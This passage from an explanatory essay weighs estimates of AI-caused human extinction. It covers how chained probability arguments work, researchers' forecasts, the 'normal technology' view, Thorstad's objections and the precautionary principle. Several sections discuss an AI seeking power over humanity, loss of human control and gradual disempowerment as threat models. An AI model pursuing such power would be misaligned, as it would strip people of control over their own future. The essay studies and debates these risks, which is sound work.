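which is ten times as high. Links between steps can also lower the result. If machines could do everyone's job (premise 1), frightened governments might agree to restrict them, and premise 4 would be less likely to hold.

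An outcome that can happen in several ways is also more likely than any one of them. If war, deprivation and deliberate killing each had an independent 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But they aren't independent, because all three become less likely if AI stops improving, so the total would probably be lower.

The choice of steps can determine the answer. A pessimist could list five things that must go right for humanity to survive and give each a 90% chance, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. An optimist could split one step towards disaster into three and, being reluctant to call any step nearly certain, lower the estimated chance of disaster with each split. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the optimist's mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". The calculation is most useful for finding which step people disagree about.

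### Those who rate the risk high

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the company with a similar warning. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

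These researchers are estimating different things. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, which he could think unlikely. If he saw an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and a 10% risk in that case, his overall estimate would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. Details also get lost in retelling. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Amanda Shendruk objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific without any data behind them. Her objection is fair, but she also changes his deadline from "within the next decade" to 2030, which makes his estimate much more alarming.

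The warnings grew more urgent after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people who fear AI. Zvi, who shares much of the alarm, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that humanity could lose control during 2027 but probably won't.

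Many of these people know one another and read the same arguments, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their opinions independently. Outsiders also can't inspect much of the evidence behind METR's report. But staff at the leading companies see unreleased models that academics don't. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This may be because company researchers know more, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at such companies.

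Some critics reject such forecasts altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, adds that designing a lethal virus is only a small part of making and spreading one. Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, replies that an AI might use an automated laboratory. Xing's objection counts against one route to extinction, an engineered virus, but not against gradual disempowerment. Khlaaf's applies most strongly to forecasters who don't say what they expect to see before the catastrophe.

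### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to adopt those products, which is much slower. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around the new machines. They expect hospitals and courts to be slow to hand decisions to AI, for good reasons such as liability. In the meantime, they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

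They also doubt that competition always punishes caution. Uber sold its self-driving car unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California after an accident, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Customers and regulators can make safety an advantage. This directly challenges premise 3, though it works best where accidents are visible and the injured can sue. It is weaker for an army that lets AI choose its targets, because the army doesn't answer to customers or a licensing office.

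The usual reply is that workplaces may not need to be rebuilt for AI. An agent that uses the same computer and email as a clerk can take over the clerk's work without new equipment, and can help with its own installation. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in little over a year. But few organizations are as willing to use AI as Anthropic, and it doesn't have to persuade patients or voters, as hospitals and governments do.

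Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton published a statement of common ground with some of the team behind *AI 2027*. They agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, and that a system able to do everything people do would not be one if it arrived soon. They therefore disagree mostly about premise 1 and its timing. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make society more resilient whoever turns out to be right, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

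### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written a long series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*. He thinks that writers on existential risk give high probabilities to extraordinary events on very little evidence, and that a small, like-minded community then repeats the figures until they look like findings. He objects to Carlsmith's argument on the grounds that even if power would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would try to take it from all of humanity. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that improvements get harder to find. For example, keeping up the old pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

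Carlsmith's defenders can answer that he put that step at only 40%, which already allows for considerable doubt. METR's finding also counts somewhat against Thorstad, since AI appears to have sped up research at one company, though a single doubling is far less than years of self-reinforcing growth.

Thorstad has another argument, which accepts the high estimates and turns them against a common reason for quoting them. Many writers say that preventing extinction has astronomical value because of all the centuries to come. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

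v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 10%, the future is worth 9 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 9%, raises that to 9.1. If r is 20%, the future is worth 4 centuries, and the same proportional cut, to 18%, raises that to 4.1. The gain is a tenth of a century either way, because people saved from one danger soon face the next.

The result depends on the risk staying high. If it falls to 0.1% per century after this one, cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% adds 10 centuries to humanity's expected future. Toby Ord and others expect such a fall if humanity gets through the present period. Pessimists who appeal to the distant future therefore need to argue that the risk will later be low, as well as that it is high now. Those who care mainly about the eight billion people now alive don't need to show that the risk will fall.

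### Acting when experts disagree

Müller and colleagues base a policy on this disagreement, using the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

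Their conclusion goes further than the declaration, which covers only "cost-effective" measures and doesn't require assuming the worst. The most pessimistic answer to AI Impacts' survey was 100%, so a government that followed their rule literally would have to plan as though catastrophe were certain.

Boudry replies that caution can also harm people. Considering only the harms of a new technology, and not the harms of doing without it, will sometimes lead to deaths. Opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running, and he blames their smoke for tens of thousands of early deaths. He also blames resistance to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, though Covid-19 caused far more clots.

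Boudry doesn't think this settles the matter for AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for dangers that are terrible and irreversible, and Boudry allows that AI might qualify. If the pessimists are right, he writes, not even immortality would be worth the gamble. He still questions who counts as an expert. Engineers know how models work, but whether a system has goals of its own is partly a question for biologists and psychologists, and he thinks many engineers wrongly picture AI as an evolved creature.

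People with very different estimates of the risk can still support some of the same measures. Suppose that delaying the most advanced AI by a year would cause a million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, but would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it causes if the total risk is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the researchers' 10% are both above that threshold, so both groups could support the delay even though their estimates differ by a factor of 26. If the delay removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the median researcher would oppose it. Few surveys cover how much a particular treaty or pause would reduce the risk.
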